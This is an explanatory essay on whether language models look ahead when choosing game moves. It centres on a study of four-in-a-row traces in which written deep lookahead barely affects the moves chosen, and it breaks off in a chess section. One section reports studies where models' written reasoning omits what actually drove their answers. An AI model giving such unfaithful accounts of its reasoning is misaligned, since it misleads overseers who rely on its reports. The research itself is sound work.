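# Do language models plan their moves when they reason about strategy?

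## What would make deliberation count as planning

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. Many current models write out some working before they answer. This is called the chain of thought, and a single instance of it is a reasoning trace. When such a model plays a game, the trace often resembles a careful player's notes, with candidate moves, the opponent's likely replies and a conclusion. Researchers disagree about whether writing these notes is how the model picks its move, or whether another process would have picked the same move without them.

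Reading a model's notes is not enough to tell whether it planned. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model that had practised tic-tac-toe through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Given a board with two empty squares, the model writes that if Player 2 takes the right-hand square of the middle row, Player 1 will have to block in the centre, and that Player 2 should therefore take that square "to force a win". It then makes an optimal move. But an X already stands in the centre, so the predicted reply is illegal, and the model's description of the board also gets the number of pieces wrong. The optimal move is weaker evidence of planning than it sounds, because if X moved first, as the piece counts suggest, Player 2 is O and loses whichever square it takes, so both moves are optimal.

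At least four processes could have produced that paragraph and that move. The model may have chosen the square because of its written lookahead, meaning its consideration of positions that could follow, so that a different forecast would have led to a different choice. It may have relied on a shallower judgement in the same text, such as "this square blocks a line", with the forecast making no difference. It may have settled on the square before writing anything, then written a justification. Or it may have worked through later moves in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, without writing them down. These possibilities can overlap, since a choice made before the writing began may itself have come from internal calculation. In every case, an observer sees a paragraph of strategy followed by a reasonable move.

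### Policies, trees and lookahead

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. An agent following a reactive policy chooses based on the present situation or recent history, without evaluating future consequences at the time of acting. A driver who brakes at the sight of red lights follows a reactive policy. An agent plans when it chooses actions by representing their future consequences, and the representation affects what it does. A written forecast is easy to observe, so most of the difficulty is in telling whether it affected the agent's choice.

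To represent consequences, an agent needs a model of the environment, which is anything that predicts what follows from an action. A language model may or may not contain a model in this sense. In chess, the rules supply all of the environment model except what the opponent will choose. A player can use this model to build a search tree, with the current position at the root, a branch for each move under consideration, further branches for the replies, and so on. A ply is one move by one player, and the depth of a tree is the number of plies it reaches.

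Suppose a player is choosing between moves A and B in a small game tree, and scores positions so that higher is better for her. The board scores 5 after A and 2 after B. The opponent has two replies to A, which lead to scores of 4 and −10, and two replies to B, which lead to 1 and 3. If she scores only the position right after her own move, she makes the myopic choice and plays A. The minimax rule instead assumes that the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for her. A is then worth −10 and B is worth 1, so she plays B. In a deeper tree, the rule is repeated from the bottom up, taking the highest value on her turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

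A myopic player could have written out the whole tree, including the replies, and still played A. Her notes would be identical to the minimax player's.

### Planning beforehand

In reinforcement learning, "planning" has a broader meaning. It covers any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. This can happen at two times. In decision-time planning, the agent looks ahead from its current situation, picks an action and usually discards the results. Chess programs can work this way because they have seconds or minutes per move. In advance planning (textbooks call it background planning), the agent simulates many situations before they arise and stores what it learns about which actions turn out well. When one of those situations comes up, it only has to look up the answer. This is faster, so it suits tasks where a late action is useless.

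The robot policy in *When to Plan* (2026) is a current example. A planner with an accurate model of the environment solves a set of familiar tasks, and a second system learns to copy its trajectories. The copy is reactive, meaning it does no lookahead, but on familiar tasks its actions still benefit from the planner's lookahead. A third component decides at each step whether to use the copy or plan afresh. The main setting counts a planning step as taking 50% more time than a reactive one. Planning is worth the extra time mostly on tasks unlike those the copy learned from.

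Language models train on games, commentary and strategy guides by people who did look ahead, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever moves led to wins many turns later. A model can therefore make a far-sighted move without looking ahead at the time, because the planning happened earlier and was possibly done by a person. This is the main reason good play alone is poor evidence of whether a model plans when it chooses a move.

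### The quarrel of the 1980s

In the 1980s, the classical approach to AI planning used one program to work out a sequence of actions from a known starting point to a goal, and a simpler program, the executive, to carry it out. Agre and Chapman (1987) objected that everyday activity is mostly improvised, and built a program called Pengi to support their argument. Pengi played the video game Pengo, in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them.

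*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) works through a situation from the game in which no ice cube is in line with the bee. If the penguin kicks a certain cube to the right, it will slide into another cube and stop in line with the bee. A planner would produce four steps: go to the left of the cube, kick it, go to the top of the cube, kick it again. Pengi may well do the same four things without constructing a plan. Its circuits respond to spatial patterns on the screen that tend to precede a kill, and each action creates the pattern that prompts the next. Pengi makes the final kick because a cube is now in line with a bee, whereas an executive carrying out the plan would make it because it is step four. An observer could not tell the two apart by watching this one attack, but could probably do so by moving the bee between steps.

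In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) kept the planner but replaced the sequence of actions with a universal plan, which specifies a reaction to every situation the planner anticipates. The environment determines which parts of the plan the robot uses. *Reactive* became the common label for such systems, and *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes them as responding promptly to input with very little or no planning ahead. Agre and Chapman considered the phrase "reactive planning" a contradiction in terms.

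The sharpest criticism of universal plans was a counting argument in Ginsberg's 1989 paper *Universal Planning*. Take a robot with n yes-or-no sensors and a possible primitive actions. The sensors distinguish 2ⁿ situations, and a universal plan must assign some combination of the actions to each one, so there are (2ᵃ) raised to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans. At most 16ᵍ(g + n)²ᵍ⁺ᵃ different circuits can be built from g logic gates, because each gate is one of sixteen types and each wire starts at one of the gates or sensors. To have a circuit for every universal plan, g must be on the order of 2ⁿ, which is something like a billion gates for thirty sensors. Ginsberg concluded that an agent cannot store its response to everything and must do some thinking at run time. In chess, a human who plans to attack the queen need not prepare for an opponent who leaves it to be captured, but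 a universal plan must include a response to every such blunder.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count applies to arbitrary functions and that useful tasks are not arbitrary. The same count would imply that vision is impossible, since the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. Chapman supported this reply with Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them using a central circuit of 152 gates and a visual system that keeps track of a few marked points. Chapman also denied that Pengi was reactive, partly because it too keeps a little memory of where it has been looking. That depends on how "reactive" is defined, and for the question of decision-time planning, a policy that consults recent history but never evaluates a future is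 still reactive.

I think most readers would now agree that Chapman had the better argument about size. A compact rule can do a great deal in a structured domain, so competent play does not prove that a language model is thinking ahead. But a weaker form of Ginsberg's point still holds. The further a situation is from anything the rule's maker prepared for, the more likely it is that acting well requires working something out on the spot.

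### Plans as commitments

Philosophers of action treat plans differently, as commitments that are valuable largely because they save thinking. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) starts from the fact that deliberation takes time, during which the world changes. An agent who has decided to attend a meeting does not keep weighing whether to go. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and assumes she will attend when she thinks about the rest of the day.

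Their design for an artificial agent has a filter that discards options incompatible with existing plans, and an override that lets an exceptional option through for reconsideration. The override is hard to set, because an agent that reconsiders at every surprise saves no deliberation by planning, while one that never reconsiders will keep following a plan that is going wrong. Plans should also be partial. Someone can decide to buy a book without deciding whether to pay in cash, until a plan to spend all their cash at lunch rules that out. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) applies the idea to a system with a small language model. Once the model's plan passes a safety check, the agent sets aside its reactive policy and follows the plan until it is complete, revised or has failed.

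Commitment and lookahead can each occur without the other. A chess program that starts a new search each turn evaluates possible futures but commits only to its next move. Someone who decided last year never to lend money, and refuses today without thinking about it, is keeping a commitment without looking ahead. A language model that announces at the start of a repeated game that it will cooperate until the other player cheats has written a policy for itself. Whether it has a plan in Bratman's sense depends on how the announcement affects its choices in later rounds.

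An agent can follow a plan without following it exactly. Agre and Chapman distinguished the plan as a program, which an executive runs mechanically, from the plan as a communication, which an intelligent user interprets. In their example, three people who did not know the area found a Boston subway station using a few short walking directions, although the directions omitted a fence, a missing street sign and a parking lot. Agre and Chapman also suggested that using one's own plan is much like taking instructions from someone else. This is almost literally true of a language model, because its plan is a text that it must read back and apply to the current board. A small departure from the declared plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan did not affect the model's moves.

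### Why fixed weights do not decide the question

In ordinary use, a language model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. The network uses the same arithmetic every time to turn a text into probabilities for the next token. Because it applies a fixed rule to its present input, it might seem to be reactive by construction.

Whether a fixed rule plans depends on what it computes. A chess engine is a fixed rule too. Its program does not change between moves, and apart from timing and random choices, it always gives the same reply to the same position. It still looks ahead, because it chooses that reply by searching through future positions.

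Language models add a complication of their own, which is that their output becomes their input. The notation in *As Expected?* (2026), a paper on software agents, makes this easy to see. The action at step t is

aₜ = π(q, oₜ, cₜ),

where π is the policy, q the task, oₜ the current observation and cₜ the context, which holds the history so far and may include reasoning traces. Keep π, q and oₜ fixed and write a forecast into cₜ, and the action can change. Each token may be a reflex to the text before it, and a few thousand such reflexes could still add up to a search, much as a person with a simple procedure and a sheet of paper can do long division. Whether they do add up to one is an empirical question. (The same paper calls an agent "reactive" whenever it takes one action per call to the model, even if the model writes out its reasoning each time. That usage concerns how often the system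 consults the model and has no bearing on whether the model looks ahead.)

The best-known argument from the architecture comes from Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They point out that a language model takes constant time to produce each token, while hard problems do not take constant time. For example, a model asked whether a statement follows from a set of axioms will answer yes or no as quickly as it answers any other question, even though no procedure is guaranteed to settle this in finite time when the answer is no. They conclude that the model cannot be doing principled reasoning. The argument is sound for a model that must answer in its first token. But a model that writes before answering does more computation the more it writes, so the constant time per token does not limit the total. Kambhampati and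 colleagues anticipate this objection in a footnote, replying that chain of thought changes the nature of the prompt or of the training. That seems right, but it concedes the objection, because we need to explain the behaviour of the model together with the text it writes.

A model that writes more is not necessarily searching more. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested small networks trained only on the step-by-step records of A*, a classical algorithm for finding shortest paths. Even in these networks, output length was only loosely related to problem difficulty.

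### Three ways of arguing about it

Kambhampati and colleagues hold that language models cannot plan, or check plans, by themselves, and should propose candidate plans for external programs to verify. In one of their earlier studies, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans could be executed and reached the goal. Their 2024 results include Blocksworld, a standard task of rearranging stacks of blocks. Without a worked example in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems. It solved none when the researchers gave the objects and actions misleading names but kept the structure of the problems the same. GPT-4's score fell from 210 to 1. A conventional planning program does equally well whatever the names are, so the researchers inferred that the models were retrieving approximate plans from memory.

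They also offered an explanation of why others had been more impressed. Planning requires knowing actions and standard recipes, and assembling them into a sequence whose steps do not interfere with one another. Language models have a great deal of this knowledge, and a reader who asks for a wedding plan but never carries it out will not notice if the steps are badly assembled.

This evidence is out of date as a measure of what models can do. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at Blocksworld-type tasks and produce close to optimal plans. The renaming experiment is still useful as a method because it changed only the wording and kept the consequences of every action the same. A choice based on consequences should stay the same under that change.

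A second group of researchers infers planning from performance. On this view, a system that solves problems which require planning can plan, so strong results in competitive programming, mathematics and strategic games are direct evidence of planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) is a careful example of this approach. It breaks planning into eight skills, including judging whether an action is possible, predicting the state that follows and checking whether a plan reaches its goal. Models attempt 1,040 items under conditions that range from answering directly to using a workspace where they write out the states they visit, and the pattern of successes is the paper's evidence for two distinct planning abilities. Such work can show much about what models can do and where extra writing helps. It cannot distinguish looking ahead at the moment of choice from using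 the stored results of earlier planning, unless the problems are so unfamiliar that no stored result would fit.

The remaining approach is to identify the algorithm that produces the choice. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* does this for Gemini's success with blocks. It considers whether the model works down each tower step by step, using its written tokens as working memory, or picks up the right path from associations among the problem's tokens without deducing each step. The traces are structured in a way that favours the step-by-step account, and they grow steadily longer as the plans do, which also favours it. I would give more weight to the growth in length than to the structure, because I would also expect an orderly trace from a model that has learned to write like someone searching.

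Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, argue that both optimists and pessimists have relied on outcomes without examining the reasoning. They ask separately whether traces contain search and whether that search drives the decision. In the board game they studied, the models write out deep lookahead, but a myopic rule best predicts their moves.

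### Why the written reasoning may mislead

Written reasoning is faithful when it reflects what determined the action. There is no strong reason to expect this by default, because training rewards text that resembles human reasoning or ends in a correct answer, whether or not it matches the computation behind it. Two early experiments, both from 2023, made the problem well known. Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option (A). Models then favoured (A) on new questions and wrote plausible explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with filler. These changes often altered the final answer on some tasks but hardly ever did on others. The models in both studies are long superseded, but the methods are still in use.

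Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens of a reasoning trace are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but not a faithful explanation of the computation, even though people can sometimes read them as a logical argument. The paper instead treats the tokens as state, similar to the intermediate results that a calculation stores and reuses. An experiment could therefore show that a model needs its text to play well without showing whether the text works through the meaning a human reader finds in it.

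### Four tests

If neither the architecture nor the score nor the text can settle the matter, experiments have to. Four questions do most of the work.

**Does the reasoning represent futures?** Researchers can look for later positions and anticipated replies in written reasoning and assemble them into a search tree. To look inside the network, they use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information, such as the move after next, from the activations. Planning requires representing futures, but finding such representations falls well short of proving that the model plans. The myopic player's notes contained the opponent's replies, and a network's activations can likewise carry information that no later computation uses.

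**Does the action change when someone removes or alters that representation?** Answering this requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes the text or the activations and measures whether the action changes. The expected result depends on how the model produced the move.

| What chose the move | Delete only the deeper lookahead from the text | Delete all the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
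| Written lookahead | Move often changes | Move often changes |
| A shallow judgement in the text | Move stays | Move often changes |
| A choice made before writing | Move stays | Move stays |
| Planning inside the network | Move stays | Move stays, but altering the activations that encode later moves changes it |

Changing a model's reasoning may leave its move unchanged even if the model relied on that reasoning, because two different routes can lead to the same best move. Interventions can also mislead by doing damage. A model given a mangled trace may play badly because the text is strange, whether or not the missing part mattered. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a study of planning in activations. It counts a model as planning for a later word only if the model represents that word early and suppressing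 the representation both removes the word and changes the words in between. Where suppression produces gibberish, the paper labels the case "can't say".

One test of planning is whether a model's action changes when only the future consequences change. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and each can gain today by cheating but risks retaliation tomorrow. An experimenter can keep today's payoffs fixed and vary the chance that the players will meet again. A player who plans should cheat more readily as that chance falls, while a policy based only on the present payoffs and the last few moves should not change. However, a model trained on a lot of game theory may associate the words "final round" with cheating and pass the test without evaluating anything. The result is therefore stronger evidence of planning when the change in the future takes an unfamiliar form.

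**Does the plan persist over later steps?** This is Bratman's question. A chess engine that starts over on each move fails this test while passing all the others. A model can also pass merely because its declared plan matches a habit it already had. The test is therefore informative when the plan and the habit lead to different moves, for example when a model that usually retaliates has promised to forgive one betrayal and has just been betrayed.

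## Four-in-a-row: lookahead that is written but not used

Chen and colleagues argue that language models write out deep lookahead but choose moves myopically. Their evidence is a statistical comparison and a deletion experiment, each with a gap that the other only partly fills.

### The game and the traces

Four-in-a-row uses a grid of four rows and nine columns. Players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where pieces drop to the bottom of a column. The first to line up four pieces horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many to memorise. Chen and colleagues preferred it to chess and Go because those games are so common in training data that a model might simply recall good moves. Psychologists had also modelled how people play it.

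The researchers held a tournament among 27 entrants, with some models entered twice at different levels of reasoning effort. Every pair played four games, for 1,404 games in all. The analysis excludes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and eleven others because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. The other 14, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, produced 9,696 complete traces.

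GPT-5 then converted each trace into a search tree. It recorded every move explicitly considered in the trace, with the model's candidate moves at depth 1, the opponent's replies at depth 2, and so on. A simple program that collects coordinates could not do this, because traces also contain coordinates that only describe the board. Such a program found 18.1 coordinates per trace, while a human reader counted 6.3 considered moves.

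To validate the judge, a human annotator transcribed 140 traces by hand, ten from each model. The comparison used a similarity score,

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one tree into the other) / (size of the larger tree),

which came to 0.956. Judge and annotator agreed on the greatest depth in 98.6% of traces and on the entire tree in 75.0%. The judge found 97.3% of the annotator's moves at depth 1 but only 83.7% at depth 4. It also added spurious deep moves at about the same rate, so its errors should not make the trees look systematically shallow. They do make the deep parts noisier, which puts any rule that relies on those parts at a slight disadvantage.

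The trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth that ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models and a mean of 1.78. Models with bigger trees won more often, and GPT-OSS-120B both searched more and won more at its higher effort setting. When the researchers predicted win rate from depth and breadth (the number of candidate first moves) together, breadth had a clear effect (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025) and depth had no detectable effect (−0.015, p = 0.82). This is weak evidence against a separate effect of depth, because models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, and there were only about fourteen models.

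### Four rules for turning a tree into a move

To see how the models used their trees, Chen and colleagues compared four rules for getting from a tree to a move. All four share a heuristic, which is a quick score for a position. They took it from van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, who had used it to predict human moves in the same game:

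h(s) = w₀[φ₀(s, self) − φ₀(s, opp)] + Σᵢ wᵢ[C_self φᵢ(s, self) − C_opp φᵢ(s, opp)]

Here s is a position, and φ₀ gives credit for pieces near the centre. The four features φᵢ count patterns in lines that the opponent has not blocked: two connected pieces, two unconnected pieces, three in a row and four in a row. The weights w set how much each pattern counts. A factor C multiplies the patterns of the player about to move, since three in a row can be worth more to someone who can complete it immediately. The other player's factor is 1.

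Suppose a trace considers two moves, A and B. The position scores 5 right after A and 3 right after B. The opponent's most damaging reply lowers the score to −4 after A and to 1 after B. In the table, V is the value of a position, and s′ stands for the positions that follow it in the tree.

| Rule | Value of a candidate move | A | B | Preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | V(s) = h(s), right after the move | 5 | 3 | A |
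| Full-tree | V(s) = h(s) at the ends of the tree; elsewhere the highest V(s′) on the model's turn and the lowest on the opponent's | −4 | 1 | B |
| Discount | V(s) = h(s) at the ends of the tree; elsewhere (1 − γ)h(s) + γ × (the highest or lowest V(s′), as above) | 5 − 9γ | 3 − 2γ | A if γ < 2/7, B if γ > 2/7 |
| No-tree | V(s) = h(s) for every legal move, mentioned or not | 5 | 3 | A, unless an unmentioned move scores above 5 |

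The discount rule blends the myopic rule (γ = 0) with the full-tree rule (γ = 1). For A it gives 5(1 − γ) − 4γ = 5 − 9γ, and for B it gives 3(1 − γ) + γ = 3 − 2γ. These are equal at γ = 2/7, or about 0.29, where the preference switches.

A softmax converts values into probabilities by dividing exp(V) for each move by the sum of exp(V) over all the candidates. In this example, the myopic rule plays A 88% of the time, and the full-tree rule plays B 99% of the time. For each language model, the researchers found the weights, C, and γ that made its actual moves as probable as possible, then checked which rule fit best.

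### The myopic rule predicts better

The myopic rule beat the full-tree rule for all 13 models that had enough usable trees. On 1,748 turns, exactly one of the two rules picked the model's move. The myopic rule did so on 1,236 of those turns and the full-tree rule on 512. When the researchers let γ vary, it settled near zero for every model.

Knowing which moves a model considered still helps predict its choice, since all three rules that use the trees beat the no-tree rule. It helped most with models that considered only a few moves, because each of those moves had a good chance of being chosen.

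Chen and colleagues also checked whether their method could distinguish the two rules. They generated artificial choices from each rule, using the real trees, and fitted both rules to each set of choices. For 12 of the 13 models, the rule that generated the choices fit them better in both cases. The exception was Kimi-K2-Instruct, which had the least data.

Another check replaced the patterns borrowed from human play with plain counts of each player's pieces in every line of four squares. The myopic rule again beat the full-tree rule for all 13 models, and γ was zero for ten of them. For the other three it was 0.21 (GPT-OSS-120B at high effort), 0.23 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking) and 0.44 (GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort). The paper calls these values small, but 0.44 would switch the choice from A to B in the worked example. So for a few models, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that deeper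 positions count for less, rather than for nothing.

### Deleting parts of the reasoning

A good statistical fit cannot show that the text caused the move, so the researchers edited the traces of three models and had each model choose again. Claude Opus 4.7 first labelled each paragraph with its role, the candidate move it belonged to, and the depth of each imagined future move it contained. On a sample of 150 paragraphs, it found 98.2% of the imagined moves that a human annotator had marked. The researchers then cut paragraphs, replaced the original reasoning with the edited trace, and made the model answer immediately so that it could not redo the analysis in writing.

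They always removed the paragraphs that stated the final decision, because the model could otherwise copy its move from them. The table gives the share of turns on which the move changed, with the three models in the same order throughout.

| Text deleted | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of an unchosen move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
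| The same, but with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but with depth-1 and depth-2 paragraphs restored | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting the final decision alone changed at most 2.1% of moves. Deleting the analysis of the chosen move changed a third or more, while deleting the analysis of some other move changed almost none. The written reasoning therefore influences the move, and these models are not just justifying a choice they had already fixed. But on roughly 40% to 68% of turns, depending on the model, the model still chose the same move after its whole branch was deleted. The opening survey of the board, which remained in the trace, may have suggested the move. The network may also have favoured the move from the board position alone.

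Restoring the depth-1 paragraphs, which name only the model's own candidate moves, brought back the original choice more than 95% of the time. Adding the depth-2 paragraphs, in which every imagined move is a reply by the opponent, made little further difference. Paragraphs that walk through a line, with a move, a reply and a counter-reply, belong to neither group and were not restored. When only the final decision was missing and all the deep analysis was in place, up to 2.1% of moves changed. With depth-1 paragraphs alone, at most 4.5% changed. All the deeper text together, including the paragraphs that were not restored, can therefore account for only a few percentage points.

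### Can a shallow paragraph carry a deep verdict?

This limit applies to a model rereading its own trace. Suppose a trace examines a move for several paragraphs, follows the replies, and ends with "so (1,4) looks strong". Because that last sentence names only the candidate move, it counts as depth 1, and the researchers would have restored it. The same goes for a paragraph that compares two candidates and prefers one. A model that has to answer immediately can copy the conclusion from such text, even when the analysis behind it has been removed.

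The deletion experiment therefore shows that a model does not need the deeper text once it has the shallow text, but leaves open whether the deeper text helped to produce the shallow text. A follow-up could delete the verdicts and keep the opening remarks, since the paragraph labels already mark where each branch's verdict comes. A more direct test would interrupt the model before it reaches a verdict, change one predicted reply from harmless to winning for the opponent, and let the model continue. If the verdict stayed the same, the model would not be using the lookahead to reach it.

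The statistical comparison partly answers the objection. If deep analysis had produced the verdicts, the moves should follow from the positions at the ends of the tree, and the full-tree rule should have predicted them well. It predicted them less accurately than the myopic rule for every model. But the strength of this answer depends on how well the full-tree rule represents what a player who uses lookahead would do.

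### Is the full-tree rule a fair stand-in for lookahead?

The myopic rule can still block immediate threats. If the opponent has three in a row with the fourth square open, a player who looks a ply further will see the loss coming and block. So will a player who never looks further but gives a large negative weight to the opponent's threes. The two players differ mainly in positions such as a fork, where the opponent's next move would create two threats at once but there is no threat on the board yet. Consistent with this, the models that did better in the tournament gave more weight to the opponent's threats relative to their own.

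Uneven traces also handicap the full-tree rule, because a model may write out replies to one candidate and none to another. In the worked example, if the trace had skipped the replies to B, the rule would compare A's −4 with B's 3, which is scored before the opponent replies. Moves the model examined would therefore tend to look worse than moves it didn't. If models write most about the moves they take most seriously, the rule will underrate those moves, and by more in models that search more deeply. Chen and colleagues found that the full-tree rule's disadvantage tended to grow with search depth. They take this as a sign that deep values do not inform the choice, but uneven trees could produce the same pattern. The factor C, which depends on whose turn it is, may correct for some of this. The test with artificial choices does not address this problem, since it only checks which of two given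 rules generated the data.

The fit also gives each model a single γ for all its turns. A model that looked ahead only when it detected a fork, and otherwise chose moves by how the current board looked, would get a γ near zero. The 512 turns on which only the full-tree rule was right might include some of these cases, or they might be due to chance.

Together, the results make it unlikely that these models choose moves by minimax over the trees they write, and fairly likely that most of the text deeper in those trees has little effect on the move. They provide much less evidence about lookahead inside the network, which never appears in a trace and which neither method could detect.

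### People playing the same game

Human players of four-in-a-row seem to look further ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues built a model that searches the most promising lines first, sometimes overlooks a pattern, and adds noise to its scores. They fitted it to each player's moves and defined planning depth as the length of the best line in its search tree, which was usually 4 to 6 moves. Depth increased over five laboratory sessions and over the first 100 games of 1,000 people who played on a phone app. The fitted model also partly predicted how long people took over a move and which squares they looked at, which supports the idea that they were really searching.

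Comparing 1.78 plies with 4 to 6 still overstates what is known about the difference, because the language-model figure counts moves that appear in a text and the human figure is inferred from behaviour. The players' own accounts contradicted the human estimate, which was also lower when the researchers let the simulated search stop once further thought was unlikely to change the decision. The more telling contrast is that the search model predicted people's moves better than the myopic model did, while the myopic model was better at predicting language models' moves.

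Complete beginners are a closer match. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play board games that were almost all new to them, mostly variants of tic-tac-toe with different boards and winning conditions. Their novice model simulates one move, scores how far it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, and selects with some randomness, which is nearly the same as the myopic rule. Over 9,892 moves, it typically gave the move a person made about 1.7 times the probability that an expert model did, which searched roughly five plies deep and scored positions more elaborately. Late in the game, deeper versions of the model did about as well, perhaps because fewer moves remain and looking ahead gets easier.

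Shallow thinking saves people effort. The novice model evaluated about 500 times fewer positions than the expert model, and its judgements of the games were still reasonable. A language model that writes out deep lines and then does not use them saves no effort, because it has already generated the text. Chen and colleagues suggest that the mismatch persists because nothing penalises a model for deliberation that does not affect its decision.

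### Other models and other games

The study covers one game and mostly models from 2025, which much stronger ones have since overtaken. No one appears to have replicated or rebutted it. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later work. It extracted trees from reasoning about Go life-and-death problems, in which a player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones. The trees' average maximum depth ranged from about 2.5 to 5.4. This count probably includes the verdict that ends each branch, so the number of moves is probably one lower.

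The models did not search deeper on harder problems, even though those problems have longer solutions. When Kimi-K2.5 had to find a move without a list of options, its average search depth was 4.8 on easy problems, 5.3 on medium ones and 4.9 on hard ones. Its accuracy fell from 27.8% to 11.0% to 4.4%. Bai and colleagues conclude that the width and depth of a search matter less than whether it concentrates on the right move. This agrees with the four-in-a-row result on depth, although in that game broader searches were associated with winning.

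But their main measure does not show that the search guides the choice. It scores a model higher for writing more about the correct move, and a model that had already settled on that move would probably write more about it anyway. They also did not edit the reasoning to see whether the answer would change.

### When it makes sense to ignore a forecast

Disregarding one's own deep analysis looks irrational, but it can be the better policy if the analysis is unreliable. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied a planner that has to estimate from limited data how its environment responds to actions. Its performance depends on rewards discounted at a true rate γ₀, but it may plan with a smaller γ, which means a shorter horizon. With high probability, the loss from acting on the resulting plan is at most

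(γ₀ − γ)R / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) √(log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n).

R is the largest possible reward, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon γ, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The left-hand term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ₀. The right-hand term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ, because errors accumulate over more steps and more policies could be optimal, and it falls as n increases. The best horizon is therefore usually intermediate, and it lengthens as the data improve. Jiang and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 small random environments. Their γ discounts later rewards, while the γ in the four-in-a-row study weights values passed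 back up a tree, but the reason for keeping it low is similar.

Game theorists use the term pathology for a related effect, in which deeper minimax search leads to worse decisions. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) gives a simple case. A player has two moves, and the evaluation of any position as won or lost is wrong with probability e. Searching one ply deeper misjudges the player's position with probability e² if both moves win, e(1 − e) if only one wins, and 1 − (1 − e)² if both lose. When e is 10%, the extra ply lowers the error to 1% if both moves win and 9% if only one does, but raises it to 19% if both lose.

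In practice, deeper search almost always made chess and checkers programs stronger. Deeper planning also seems to help in four-in-a-row, at least for people. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 rating points that players gained over five sessions to it. But in another experiment, players with 20 seconds per move planned more deeply than players with 5 seconds, yet played no better. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit.

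Language models often lose track of the board, which is a good reason for them not to rely on their forecasts. One trace in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* describes a tic-tac-toe board with three pieces on it as having a single empty square. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) measures the problem in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where models could try out a line on a simulated board before committing to a move. Of 6,749 lines that the simulator accepted, 32.3% ran into an illegal move. Even a legal line may be wrong, because the simulator does not check whether the opponent would really make the predicted replies. Still, the strongest models won fewer games without the simulator, so they apparently benefit from lookahead when something else keeps track of the pieces.

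Chen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the myopia they found arises because the model ignores deep lines as unreliable. They also suggest that the network may be unable to pass values back up a tree scattered across a long text, or may have learned to respond to visible threats instead. The first two explanations predict different results if the model receives a correct board after every imagined move. If it ignores deep lines because they are unreliable, it should then give them more weight. If it cannot combine the values, correct boards will not help much, and it would need either training that rewards acting on lookahead or an external program to do the search.

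## Chess: how training affects the match between reasoning and move

Chen and colleagues compared models that were already trained, so they could measure a gap between written lookahead and moves but not determine how it arose. In chess, several groups have trained small language models, varied what the models learned from, and recorded when the moves did not match the reasoning.

### What memory can explain

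Chess suits this work because a program can check most of what a model writes. It can list every legal move in a position and so detect any illegal move in a reasoning trace. A chess engine such as Stockfish, which plays far better than any person, can score each legal move, usually in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Researchers can therefore grade single moves as well as whole games, and reward good moves automatically during training.

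Chen and colleagues avoided chess because a model may be recalling a recorded game, most obviously in the opening. *Game Arena* (2026), an account of a benchmark in which models play each other, reports that every model favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. Stockfish's evaluations showed that differences in strength appeared mainly after the opening. Most positions at that stage are new, so exact recall explains little, although models can still apply general rules learned in training.

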